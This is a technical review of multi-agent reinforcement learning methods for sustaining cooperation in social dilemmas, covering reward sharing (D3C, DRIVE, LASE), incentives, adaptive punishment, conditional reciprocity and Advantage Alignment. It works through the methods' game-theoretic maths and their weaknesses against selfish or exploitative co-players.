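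Learned incentives can also stop working when the size of the rewards changes. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that LIO agents cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma with its original payoffs but did much worse when all the payoffs were rescaled, although the dilemma was the same. They propose DRIVE, a method in which agents don't have to learn the size of incentives. An agent whose latest reward was at least as good as expected announces that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and the announced one, and both agents adjust their training rewards by that difference.

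In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, this exchange swaps the payoffs whenever one player defects and the other cooperates. In the running example, the defector's 4 goes to the cooperator, and the defector gets 0. Cooperation is then dominant, and it stays dominant if the payoffs are rescaled or shifted. This gives the same payoff table as two agents with α = 1, who care only about each other's payoffs. Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with LIO under four patterns of changing rewards. DRIVE sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Coins and a version of Commons Harvest, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to zero. LIO sustained it only in four-player Coins. DRIVE depends on honest reports, and an agent that sends false differences can penalize co-players that have done nothing wrong.

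## What D3C achieved in experiments and where it stalls

Gemp and colleagues tested D3C in a road network game and a continuous prisoner's dilemma, where agents could calculate exact gradients for their shares, and in games where reinforcement learners had to find good shares by trial. The exact version came very close to the best possible outcome. The trial-based version also improved on selfish learning, but its progress was less steady and sometimes slow.

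### A shortcut that slows every driver

In the road network of Gemp and colleagues, four drivers travel from S to E through either A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to E are narrow, so the travel time on each is 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers using it. The roads from A to E and from S to B always take 45 minutes. If two drivers take each route, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

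Now suppose the city adds an instant connection from A to B. A driver who takes S–A–B–E replaces a 45-minute road with a narrow one, which takes at most 40 minutes even with all four drivers on it. The shortcut is a dominant action, so all four drivers take it and each needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. This effect, where an extra road makes selfish drivers slower, is called Braess's paradox. The best average is still 65 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

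Gemp and colleagues ran the network 1,000 times from random starting strategies. Without the shortcut, selfish drivers and D3C drivers did equally well. With it, selfish drivers ended up with 80-minute commutes, while D3C drivers averaged close to 65 minutes. D3C drivers also had shorter average commutes than selfish drivers across 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox.

Drivers must share much of their loss to stay at the best outcome. From that outcome, a driver who switches to the shortcut saves 15 minutes but delays two others by 10 minutes each. If every driver divides the loss it gives away equally among the other three, they all stay off the shortcut only if each keeps less than 4/13 (about 31%) of its own loss. A fully shared objective would have each keep 25%. If drivers share only with the two on the other route, they can keep up to 40%. D3C agents start out keeping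 99%, far above both limits.

*Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested D3C with goals other than total welfare. In ten runs on this network, agents that aimed for both short and equal commutes had shorter average commutes than agents that aimed only for short ones. The equality term evidently made the best outcome easier to find.

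### The ten-player dilemma is milder than it looks

In the two-player continuous dilemma, each player chooses one number. In the n-player version, each player chooses a separate number for every co-player. Player i's number xᵢⱼ is how far it cooperates with player j, and 0 means defection. Player i's loss is the sum of these terms:

- xᵢⱼ² for each co-player j, because i prefers to defect.
- (xⱼᵢ − c)² for each co-player j, because i wants j to cooperate with it at level c.
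- xⱼₖ² for each ordered pair of co-players j and k, because i wants the others to defect against each other.

We can derive the price of anarchy from a single number x, which appears in every player's loss. The player it is directed at wants x to be c, and the other n − 1 players want it to be 0, so x adds (n − 1)x² + (x − c)² to the total loss. There are n(n − 1) such numbers.

At the Nash equilibrium, all of them are 0 and each adds c², for a total loss of n(n − 1)c². The total is lowest when each number is c/n. Each then adds (n − 1)c²/n, for a total of (n − 1)²c². The price of anarchy is therefore

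n(n − 1)c² / [(n − 1)²c²] = n/(n − 1)

and c cancels. Gemp and colleagues instead give n/(c(n − 1)) and say that the ratio grows without bound as c approaches 0. The error comes from writing the loss at the equilibrium as n(n − 1)c, with c in place of c². In fact c only sets the scale. Halving it halves the best numbers and divides every loss by four, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

In the main test, with ten players and c = 1, D3C reached the best joint strategy in 1,000 runs with almost no variation. But selfish players lose 9 each in this game and the best possible loss is 8.1, so D3C could cut losses by only 10%. A second test used c = 1/9. Gemp and colleagues describe this as a price of anarchy of 10, but it is the same mild dilemma with losses 81 times smaller. The test is still useful because D3C's adjustments depend on the size of the losses, but it doesn't show that D3C can resolve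 a severe dilemma among ten players. D3C also resolved the harshest version of the game, in which two selfish players each lose twice as much as they would under the best joint strategy.

The dilemma gets milder in larger groups because cooperating with one player harms all the rest. With ten players, the best level of cooperation is a tenth of what each player wants from the others.

### Cooperators and defectors in one group

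Gemp and colleagues also use this game to argue that D3C agents do better than selfish ones in a mixed group. Suppose that c = 1, that m of the n players always defect, and that the remaining k = n − m players use D3C. The defectors keep their losses to themselves, so the D3C agents have no reason to cooperate with them. They choose 0 towards each defector and 1/k towards each other. A cooperator then loses 1 for every defector, plus its part of the loss in the cooperators' own k-player game:

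m + (k − 1)²/k

Gemp and colleagues compare this with n − 1, each player's loss when everyone defects. The cooperator's advantage is then (k − 1)/k, or (n − m − 1)/(n − m).

This comparison understates the gap, because defectors also suffer when others cooperate among themselves. A defector's exact loss is n − 1 + (k − 1)/k, so the gap is twice as large, at 2(k − 1)/k. For ten players, the losses are:

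| Cooperators | Loss per cooperator | Loss per defector | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 93 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 90 |
| 8 | 8.13 | 9.88 | 84.75 |
| 10 | 8.1 | – | 81 |

A lone cooperator has nobody to cooperate with, so it chooses 0 towards everyone, behaves exactly like a defector and gains no advantage. The proposition's claim that D3C agents get a strictly lower loss is therefore true only if there are at least two of them.

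The table also shows that a few cooperators can make the whole group worse off. Two cooperators among ten each lose 0.5 less, but each of the eight defectors loses 0.5 more, so the total loss rises from 90 to 93. The total loss falls only when cooperators are in the majority.

Cooperators have an advantage only if they can cooperate with some co-players and defect against others. If each player had to choose a single level x towards everyone, a defector would lose 2x less than a cooperator, whatever the size of the group. Many social dilemmas work this way. In Clean Up, for example, an agent that cleans the river makes apples grow for everyone, including agents that never clean, so the proposition gives no reason to expect cooperators to do better than defectors there.

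The proof also assumes that the D3C agents reach the best outcome of their own subgame. Gemp and colleagues' experiments support this for groups made up only of D3C agents, but the proof doesn't establish it for mixed groups. For example, a D3C agent could assign part of its loss to a selfish learner that ignores it. The agent's mixed loss would fall although nobody's behaviour had changed, so the agent might shift its shares away from co-players that would respond.

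### A chase around a table

The simplest test with reinforcement learning is the game Trust-Your-Brother. Two prey and a predator stand on a ring of six cells around a table, and each episode lasts five steps. The predator is programmed to move towards the nearer prey and stop once it is next to one. A prey loses 1 whenever the predator is next to it and 0.01 whenever it tries to move. The two prey start side by side, so the threatened prey can escape only if the other moves out of its way at the same time.

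The prey blocking the way is safe where it is, so a selfish learner has no reason to take the 0.01 penalty for moving. Over 1,000 runs, D3C agents approached the maximum total return by shifting weight from their own rewards to each other's.

This dilemma is easy because moving loses the blocker only 0.01 and can save its partner 1. By the threshold c/(b + c), a weight of about 1% is enough to make moving worthwhile, and D3C agents give away 1% of their reward from the start. They still had to learn to move together, and a larger weight gives a clearer signal for that.

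### Coins: cooperation that comes and goes

Coins requires much more sharing. When an agent takes the other player's coin, it earns 1 and the other player loses 2. The agent stops gaining from this when the share it keeps of its own reward is less than twice the share it receives of the other's. If both agents share equally, each must give away more than a third of its reward.

Gemp and colleagues placed two agents on a 5 × 5 grid for episodes of 500 steps. They chose D3C's settings using five validation runs, then did ten new runs. Average returns approached those of agents trained on the players' total reward.

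Individual runs were less stable than this average suggests. In one run, the agents began by keeping 90% of their rewards. They learned to leave each other's coins alone, then went back to taking them, and later learned to cooperate again. While they were taking coins again, both agents' weights moved sharply towards selfishness. Gemp and colleagues saw similar swings under various settings.

The experiments don't establish a cause, but the learning rule suggests a plausible one. In Coins, D3C agents keep changing their shares even when they are doing well, so an agent whose shares are close to the threshold can drift across it. Its best behaviour then switches from leaving the other agent's coins to taking them.

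Gemp and colleagues describe the agents' weights as reciprocal. Changes in the two agents' weights correlated at between 0.19 and 0.34, and a permutation test comparing these values with those from shuffled pairs of agents gave p = 0.018. This is good evidence that the weights move together but weaker evidence of reciprocity, because two agents learning in the same game may react to the same events without reacting to each other.

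### Clean Up: taking turns at the river

In Clean Up, agents also face the problem of who does the unrewarded work. Gemp and colleagues trained groups of five agents, again using ten runs after choosing the settings separately. D3C agents earned more than selfish learners, in total and individually.

D3C agents also took turns at the river and in the orchard, and all of them had a positive return. When agents were trained on the group's total reward instead, two always did all the cleaning and earned nothing, while the other three ate the apples. Mohamed and colleagues later found nearly the same split among five prosocial agents, where the two that earned the least did 96% of the cleaning.

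A team reward gives agents no reason to avoid this split, because an apple counts the same whoever eats it. D3C agents keep some interest in their own apples, which may be why none of them settled into full-time cleaning.

D3C still did not match the total return of the fully cooperative agents. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), Willis and colleagues suggest that D3C falls short because it gives up some welfare to keep transfers small. This objection is sound for the general formula, but it probably doesn't explain these experiments, where the penalty on sharing had a weight of zero or close to it. The slow and noisy search for shares is a more likely cause.

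A smaller version of Clean Up can't show whether D3C or LIO is better. Yang and colleagues had used it to test LIO and reported that selfish learners failed, but the ordinary selfish learners that Gemp and colleagues trained in it reached the highest total return without any sharing. D3C came close to that level, as did LIO in its original tests.

With seven agents, the original version of D3C ran into trouble. Kwon and colleagues trained groups with three versions of D3C, which aimed for total welfare, for equality, or for both, and compared them with selfish learners and with agents trained on a team reward:

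| Training | Apples harvested | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Few | High |
| Team reward | Many | Low: two or three agents did all the cleaning |
| D3C, welfare only | Few | High |
| D3C, equality only | Few | High |
| D3C, welfare and equality | About as many as with a team reward | Much higher than with a team reward |

The groups that harvested little were equal because all their members were equally poor. Only the combined goal produced both a large harvest and a fair division. Kwon and colleagues then placed the trained agents among unfamiliar bots, such as free riders and bots that take turns. Agents trained on the combined goal had the highest average score, ahead even of agents trained in those situations, which is slightly surprising. Kwon and colleagues suspect that learning to take turns helped the combined-goal agents adapt. They used only three training runs per method,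 so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the poor harvest under the welfare goal suggests that the five-player result may not carry over to larger groups.

### When total welfare is the wrong aim

In two further examples, Gemp and colleagues argue that agents should stop short of maximising total welfare. The first is an election between two parties with two candidates each. Candidates who attack a rival within their own party damage the party's chances in the final vote, so each party faces an internal prisoner's dilemma. But between the parties, one side's gain is the other's loss. If all four candidates maximised total welfare, these gains and losses would cancel, so none of them would care which party won.

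After 1,000 training steps, each D3C candidate kept about 46% of its own loss and gave another 46% to its party colleague and about 4% to each opponent. The candidates had formed two competing teams. Gemp and colleagues checked this with the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how each candidate's gradient responds to the others' strategies. A nonzero imaginary part in these eigenvalues indicates that the parties are still competing. It was 0.21 after training, compared with 0.25 for two perfect teams and zero for four welfare maximisers.

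D3C found the teams because each agent can give different shares to different co-players. A single weight on the average of everyone else's payoff would treat allies and opponents alike.

The other example is efficient but unfair. Two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂, with the losses

f₁ = x₁²
f₂ = x₂² − 1.1x₁²

Selfish players both choose 0 and lose nothing. But raising x₁ helps player 2 slightly more than it hurts player 1, so the total loss keeps falling as x₁ grows, and welfare maximisers would push player 1's loss towards infinity. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0, player 1 loses 100 and player 2 gains 110, so the group is better off by only 10.

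D3C stopped much earlier, with a loss of 1.079 for player 1 and a gain of 1.162 for player 2. By then, player 1's training objective weighted player 1's loss about 1.1 times as much as player 2's. At that ratio, the harm and the benefit of raising x₁ cancel, so changing x₁ no longer improved player 1's objective.

D3C does not penalise inequality, though Gemp and colleagues call this implicit inequity aversion. The sacrifice was small because learning happened to stall early. Player 1 would still have done better to stay out of the arrangement, because it loses nothing under selfish play. The example works better as a warning about units. As Gemp and colleagues point out, if player 1's true loss were 2x₁², the best total would be at x₁ = 0. A mistake in measuring one player's loss could lead welfare maximisers to sacrifice that player for no benefit.

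### Good weights, poor outcome

Even perfect weights don't guarantee a good result, because gradient learners can settle in a local optimum. Gemp and colleagues show this with two players who each choose between two actions and already give equal weight to both losses. The table gives their total loss, so lower is better:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0 | −0.75 |
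| **Player 1 chooses B** | −1 | 0 |

The best outcome has player 1 choosing B and player 2 choosing A. But if the players start near the outcome with a total loss of −0.75, neither switches, because switching alone would raise the total loss to 0. They miss a quarter of the possible gain even though they share the same objective. D3C can't help by changing the weights, since they are already equal.

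Gemp and colleagues report that learners end up at the worse outcome from 3/7 (43%) of random starts. That share fits players who take turns switching to their best reply. If both players follow their gradients at the same time, from starting probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the share is 18/49 (about 37%).

Willis and colleagues point out that even when the price of anarchy is 1, players may fail to settle on one of several equally good equilibria.

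### Outcomes that no sharing can reach

D3C's guarantee that sharing neither creates nor destroys reward also restricts where it can lead the agents. Kwon and colleagues show this in the two-player continuous dilemma. Suppose agent 1 gives away a share p of its loss and agent 2 gives away a share q. Each then minimises its mixed loss by choosing

x₁ = q/(1 − p + q)
x₂ = p/(1 − q + p)

Both numbers are above 1/2 if p + q is more than 1, and both are below 1/2 if it is less. So no choice of shares can make one agent cooperate at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. A designer might want that split if one agent were better suited to the work. Kwon and colleagues prove that every combination can be reached if agents may discard part of their loss instead of passing all of it on. However, the mixed losses then no longer add up to the real total.

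Sharing also has no effect among agents that already have identical objectives, because any mixture of identical losses is the same loss. The restriction in the dilemma does not matter to designers who care only about total welfare, because the agents can still reach the dilemma's best outcome, with both agents at 1/2.

### Slow progress and public rewards

In HarvestPatch, where agents have to leave enough apples in each patch for regrowth, D3C raised the group's return above that of selfish learners, but only slowly. This fits other evidence that restraint is hard to learn. Guo and colleagues varied how much reward agents exchanged in several games. A ratio of 0.25 was enough in a mining game, but the open version of Commons Harvest required a fully common reward. D3C agents start out almost selfish and change their shares in small steps, so they take a long time to reach the heavy sharing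 some games require, especially if the benefit of restraint appears long after they have changed their shares.

The method also requires every agent to broadcast its reward to all others at every step. Gemp and colleagues note that this requires less communication than sharing policies, because a reward is one number and a policy may have many thousands of parameters. For very large groups, they suggest having each agent share its reward with a random sample of co-players or with only a few, but they leave this to future work.

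Broadcasting rewards is easy in a simulation but harder among agents with different owners, who may want to keep their rewards private. Mohamed and colleagues trained agents with fixed preferences to estimate co-players' rewards from what those co-players saw and did, and these agents cooperated without any broadcasts. If D3C agents relied on such estimates, any error would stop their mixed rewards from adding up to the true total, which is the one property D3C guarantees.

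## Exploitation by selfish co-players, and weights that respond to it

In most of the experiments so far, every agent in a group learned by the same method. An other-regarding agent that meets a selfish co-player can end up like the lone altruist in the prisoner's dilemma, which gets 0 while its co-player gets 4. An agent with a fixed weight above the threshold of 1/4 cooperates whatever its co-player does, so the co-player has no reason to cooperate in return.

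Co-players that put a small weight on the other agent's objective also cooperate less with an unconditional cooperator than with a conditional one. A co-player with α = 0.2, just under the threshold, learns to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player because that player reciprocates, but it defects against an agent that always cooperates.

### Predicting the exploiter does not help

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent is safer from exploitation if it can recognise a selfish co-player. Their agents are based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to bring about outcomes they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. In these experiments, preferring an outcome amounts to maximising the weighted objective with a fixed α. Some agents also build a model of the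 co-player during play. The model estimates how inclined the co-player is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates and how much it cares, and the agent uses it to predict the co-player's next move.

The agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Two selfish agents never cooperated, whether or not they modelled each other. Two agents with α = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. An agent with α = 0.6 paired with a selfish one kept cooperating while the other defected, and earned 4.99 less per round than the selfish agent. In a separate test against a player that always defects, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated.

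The gap of 4.99 is larger than what the agent gave up. A selfish agent in its place would have earned 1 per round instead of 0, so caring lowered its own payoff by about 1 and raised its co-player's by about 4.

Prediction can't protect this agent, because it changes the agent's expectations but not its objective. In this game, an accurate prediction can even make the agent easier to exploit. Against a cooperator, switching from defection to cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the co-player's by 3, so the agent cooperates only if α is above 0.4. Against a defector, the same switch lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 4, so α only has to be above 0.2. An agent with α = 0.3 therefore has more reason to cooperate once it is sure that its co-player will defect.

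Across many pairs of weights, Albarracin and colleagues found that the payoff gap grew with the difference between the two agents' weights. This is probably mainly because a larger difference is more likely to put the agents on opposite sides of the threshold. Agents with weights of 0.6 and 0.9, for example, both cooperate despite the difference.

Planning further ahead helped with tit-for-tat, which responds to the agent's moves, but made little difference against the other fixed strategies. An agent with α = 0.3 cooperated with tit-for-tat in 47% of rounds when it considered one round at a time and in 95% when it considered two, and its payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. Albarracin and colleagues suggest making an agent's weight depend on how much its co-player seems to care, but they have not tested this.

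### When the payments stop

Reward transfers can fail to protect a cooperator from exploitation, even though, unlike concern, they give the cooperator something in return. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a master's thesis, shows how this can happen with LIO, the method in which agents learn what rewards to send each other. In the thesis's version of LIO, the rewards an agent sends are subtracted from its own return.

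The test was a two-player game called Escape Room. An agent that goes to the door while the other holds a lever gets a reward, which Chelărescu set at 1.1. An agent that leaves its starting place in any other case loses 1. Ordinary selfish learners stayed where they were and earned 0. With LIO, one agent paid the other to hold the lever and then stopped paying. The other kept holding the lever without being paid and ended up below 0, which is worse than if it had ignored the payments from the start.

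Chelărescu's explanation is that the recipient's policy had already settled by the time the payments stopped. An agent with a settled policy rarely tries other actions, so it is unlikely to discover that staying put is now better. The sender keeps looking for ways to pay less and has no reason to resume payments as long as the recipient's behaviour doesn't change.

As a defence, Chelărescu gave the agents an action that rejects incoming rewards. This ended both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning 0. The game is a hard test for any defence of this kind. An agent loses 1 by holding the lever and the other earns 1.1 from the door, so both are better off only if the transfer between them is between 1 and 1.1.

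In Clean Up, the cleaner earned about 100 and the agent paying it lost about 60, whereas two selfish learners earned about 5 each. Whenever the payer tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cleaning. A recipient that stops working when payments fall is therefore hard to exploit, but the payer may pay far too much.

### Gifts that depend on what a co-player contributes

LASE, a method from Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, replaces the fixed share with one that an agent recalculates for each co-player at every step. The agent asks how much better the co-player's action was for it than the action it expected. With two players, the share of its reward that it gives away is

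w = (value of the actual action − expected value) / (value of the best action − value of the worst)

All of these are values to the agent itself, with everyone else's actions held fixed. If w is negative, the agent gives nothing. With N players, each share is also divided by N − 1, so the shares never add up to more than 1.

To calculate w, the agent needs to observe its co-players' actions but not their rewards. One network estimates the value of each combination of actions. Other networks predict what the co-player can see from its position and what it is likely to do there. The agent combines these predictions with the value estimates to get the expected value.

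In the prisoner's dilemma, the formula simplifies to giving away a fraction 1 − p of the agent's reward when its co-player cooperates and nothing when the co-player defects, where p is the probability of cooperation the agent expected. The agent therefore gives more the less it expected the co-player to cooperate, down to nothing if it was certain of cooperation.

Two LASE agents can easily escape mutual defection, because the first to cooperate receives nearly all of the other's payoff as a gift. But as cooperation becomes more common, the gifts shrink and defection becomes tempting again. In the running example, the learning rule in Kong and colleagues' analysis settles at both agents cooperating 75% of the time, with an average payoff of 2.5 each. In a milder prisoner's dilemma, their trained agents cooperated about 93% of the time.

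The same analysis suggests that a selfish learner can't exploit a LASE agent in this game. The LASE agent receives no gifts, so it defects, but its own gifts still induce the selfish learner to cooperate 75% of the time. Counting gifts, the LASE agent averages 2.5 and the selfish learner averages 1, which is no more than it would get from mutual defection.

Kong and colleagues found something similar in Clean Up. They placed one LASE agent among three selfish learners, and its gifts led one of the learners to clean while the LASE agent collected apples. An agent trained on the group's total reward raised the group's return by about as much, but it did all the cleaning and earned nothing. In another test, with co-players that followed fixed rules, LASE gave the most to the one that always cleaned, less to one that moved at random, and the least to one that only went for apples.

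None of these co-players tried to manipulate the gifts. A co-player that understood the rule could manipulate them by cooperating less often, which would make each act of cooperation more surprising. Against a LASE agent that defects, a co-player that cooperates with probability p averages (1 − p)(1 + 4p). This average is highest at p = 0.375, where the co-player gets 1.56 and the LASE agent only 1.19. The LASE agent still does better than under mutual defection, but it loses most of what it gained from the selfish learner.

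A fixed standard of comparison would be harder to manipulate. Kong and colleagues tested a version that assumes every action of the co-player is equally likely, so a co-player that cooperates reliably keeps receiving gifts. It performed only slightly worse, although the agents gave away more of their reward (34% instead of 22% in Coins).

LASE never imposes a penalty, so it can't lead to mutual punishment. The worst that two LASE agents can do is withhold gifts from each other.

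### Training agents not to know who their friends are

An agent that has only met cooperators has had no chance to learn how to respond to a defector. Baker (2020) therefore argues, in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, for varying the weights during training. At the start of each episode, the method divides the agents into random teams and draws random shares that determine how much of each other's reward team members receive. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these shares, and the amount of noise differs between agents.

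An agent that isn't sure whether another player is on its team can use that player's behaviour as evidence. If the other player has better information and cooperates, the two probably share rewards, so the agent will likely benefit from cooperating too. If the other player defects, they probably don't. Agents trained under this uncertainty learn to follow each other's lead. Baker then tests them in the original game, where players share no rewards.

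In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting. Baker's agents cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more often against a player that always defects than against one that always cooperates. This reciprocity required uncertainty about how rewards were shared, and it never appeared when team members shared rewards equally and knew it. The agents also had to play against earlier versions of themselves during training, which exposed them to a wider range of behaviour.

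With three players, some agents also learned to judge others by reputation. Baker let an agent watch a defector or a cooperator play against someone else, then paired the agent with the player it had watched for the first time. The agent usually defected against the defector and cooperated with the cooperator. In a harder test, an agent built trust with one partner and then chose how to treat both that partner and a defector. It cooperated more with the trusted partner, by up to 60 percentage points in some training runs, but its behaviour was far from consistent.

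This method requires control over every player's rewards during training, but afterwards the agents only need to observe behaviour. The defectors in these tests defected from the start, which makes them easy to identify. A player that cooperates until a valuable opportunity arises would look cooperative until it defected, and an agent that reciprocates can punish it only after that.

Baker also warns that a strict reciprocator may never recover from a mistake. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting. A second accident can lock them into mutual defection.

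### Judging a co-player by results

Reciprocity is harder when an agent can't see what its co-player does. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) base reciprocity on the agent's own reward rather than the co-player's actions. Their agent learns two policies in advance: a cooperative one, trained with a copy of itself to maximize the players' total reward, and a selfish one, trained to maximize only its own. During play, it uses the cooperative policy while its average reward is above a threshold and the selfish policy otherwise.

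The threshold lies between what the agent earns when both players cooperate and what it earns when it cooperates with a defector. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, these payoffs are 3 and 0. If the designer allows 10% slack below the mutual-cooperation payoff, the threshold is 2.7. Against a player that always defects, the agent cooperates once, gets 0, and then defects in every later round.

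An exploiter gains little here by imitating a cooperator. If it defects in just under 10% of rounds, the agent's average stays above 2.7 and the agent keeps cooperating. The exploiter then averages almost 3.1, compared with 3 for honest cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove more generally that, in the long run, a co-player that pushes the agent's average below the threshold earns no more than it would under mutual defection. The guarantee covers co-players that want reward for themselves, but not one that simply wants to do damage.

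Under this rule, cooperation can resume after a breakdown. If the co-player keeps cooperating while the agent defects, the agent's average rises until it passes the threshold and the agent cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer compare the co-player's cooperation to giving flowers as an apology.

Two agents that both follow the rule may be unable to return to cooperation. Suppose one defects by mistake in the first round. The other retaliates in the second, and both then have an average of 2. This is below the threshold of 2.7, so both defect and earn 1 per round, which keeps their averages below the threshold forever. If the mistake comes after ten rounds of cooperation, the victim's average stays above 2.7 and cooperation continues. The rule is therefore most vulnerable to mistakes at the start of a game.

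Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested the method in a fishing game where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, and fish mature as they swim across, so an agent cooperates by leaving young fish for the other to catch. Agents using the method cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with defectors.

They then used a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the other loses 2. The best joint strategy is to keep returning the ball so that nobody scores. In a riskier version, the other player has a 10% chance of losing 20 instead of always losing 2, so the average loss is the same. The table compares the method with a rule that judges the co-player's actions by their expected effects. "Exposure" is how much less a strategy earns against a defector than another defector would.

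| | Pong: return against itself | Pong: exposure | Risky Pong: return against itself | Risky Pong: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 18.4 | −0.7 | 23.6 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −5.8 | 0 |
| Judge by results | 0 | 4.6 | −0.2 | 12.2 |
| Judge by actions | −1.6 | 5.2 | −3.6 | 3.1 |

In ordinary Pong, judging by results works as well as judging by actions and needs much less computation. In the risky version, an agent that judges by results may go a long time without suffering a loss, so a defector can score many points before the agent's average reveals it. Co-players did better by defecting against this agent than by cooperating with it. Judging by actions avoids this problem, but the agent must see those actions and estimate their consequences.

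### Fines that stop when they fail

All of these agents respond to a defector by withdrawing cooperation. In groups, this also hurts the members who cooperate. If an agent stops cleaning a river, for example, everyone loses the benefit. Fines can target the defector alone, but they also reduce the reward of the agent that imposes them. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lets agents adjust how heavily and how often they punish.

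Each agent first trains a network to choose the co-player actions that would hurt the agent most. If the network gives a co-player's action a higher probability than random choice would, the agent treats the action as a defection and imposes a penalty that increases with that probability. The agent also tracks whether its penalties work, counting a period as a failure if the co-player defects as often as before, or about as often as its past average. The more failures it counts, the less likely it is to punish that co-player again.

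Tang and colleagues analyse a public goods game with five players, in which each contribution of 1 triples and is split equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 from its own contribution and loses 0.4. If the other four each fine a player that doesn't contribute, contributing is the better choice when each fine is above 0.1. In simulations, the agents fully cooperated with fines of at least 0.3, even when imposing a fine cost the punisher as much as 1.4. Fines of 0.2 worked only if the cost was 0.4 or less. These results assume that everyone punishes. A single punisher among selfish players would need a fine above 0.4.

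The table shows the group's total reward from the game, excluding fines, when Tang and colleagues removed each part of the method. In Snowdrift, agents give up some of their own reward to clear snow, which benefits everyone.

| | Coins | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.6 |
| Without the defection network | 0.01 | 31.8 |
| Without adjusting how often to punish | 24.62 | 119.5 |

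Nearly all of the effect on these totals came from identifying defection. Adjusting the frequency made almost no difference, because the co-players were learners that responded to fines. Adjusting it matters more against a co-player that doesn't respond, because it keeps the agent from paying for useless fines.

A selfish player can exploit that saving. Because the agent gives up on co-players that don't change, a player that ignores the early fines will soon face very few. Pretending to cooperate is harder, since the agent judges actions by how much they lower its own reward. To do this, the agent needs to see its co-players' actions, and the game must let it fine them.

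Methods that reward punishing for its own sake risk mutual punishment. Tang and colleagues compared their method with one that gives agents an extra training reward for punishing in line with the group. In Coins, both of the agents trained that way ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. Tang and colleagues' own agents get no such bonus. Their defection network also learns only from the game's rewards, so an agent doesn't treat a fine as a defection that calls for another fine.

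### Selfish agents that make cooperation pay

Opponent shaping puts no weight on co-players' objectives and relies on reciprocity between selfish agents. The original method of Foerster and colleagues requires a model of the co-player's learning, and its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules out large networks. Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs much less computation and assumes only that a co-player tends to choose actions that are valuable to itself.

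Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, give the rule for two players. An ordinary policy-gradient learner reinforces an action at time t in proportion to its advantage A₁(t), which is how much better things went for the agent than expected. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

Here A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage, γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the effect, and the sum runs over all earlier times k. The agent learns to help its co-player when the sum is positive, meaning that recent play has gone well for the agent, and to harm its co-player when the sum is negative.

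The effect is like a weight on the co-player's payoff that rises and falls with how the co-player has treated the agent. Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and the previous round went better than expected by 1. The factor on A₂ is then 0.81, well above the 1/3 that the running prisoner's dilemma requires. If the round had instead gone worse than expected by 1, the factor would be −0.81, and harming the co-player would count in favour of an action. The agent's aim is selfish throughout. Rewarding a co-player after good rounds gives the co-player a reason to produce more of them.

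Training requires the co-player's advantages, and therefore its rewards. Those rewards are available when an agent trains against copies of itself, and after training the agent needs only what it can observe during play.

Piche and colleagues tested the method on small language models. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against a defector, they lost only the first round. In a second game, two players repeatedly divide items they value differently, and each does best in the short run by demanding everything. The table shows average payoffs per round, where full cooperation would give each player about 128.

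| | Agent | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment against itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Advantage Alignment against a defector | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment against an unconditional cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| Unconditional cooperator against a defector | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Defector against a defector | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The agents lose almost nothing to defectors, but they exploit unconditional cooperators. One would expect this of selfish agents, since a co-player that cooperates whatever they do gives them no reason not to exploit it. They would therefore also exploit an other-regarding agent with a fixed weight.

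Piche and colleagues also ran the most demanding test in this section. They froze a trained agent and trained a new selfish learner against it, giving the learner every opportunity to find a weakness. The learner ended up cooperating because that was its best response. A co-player that merely imitates cooperation therefore has little to gain, at least if it has to keep playing.

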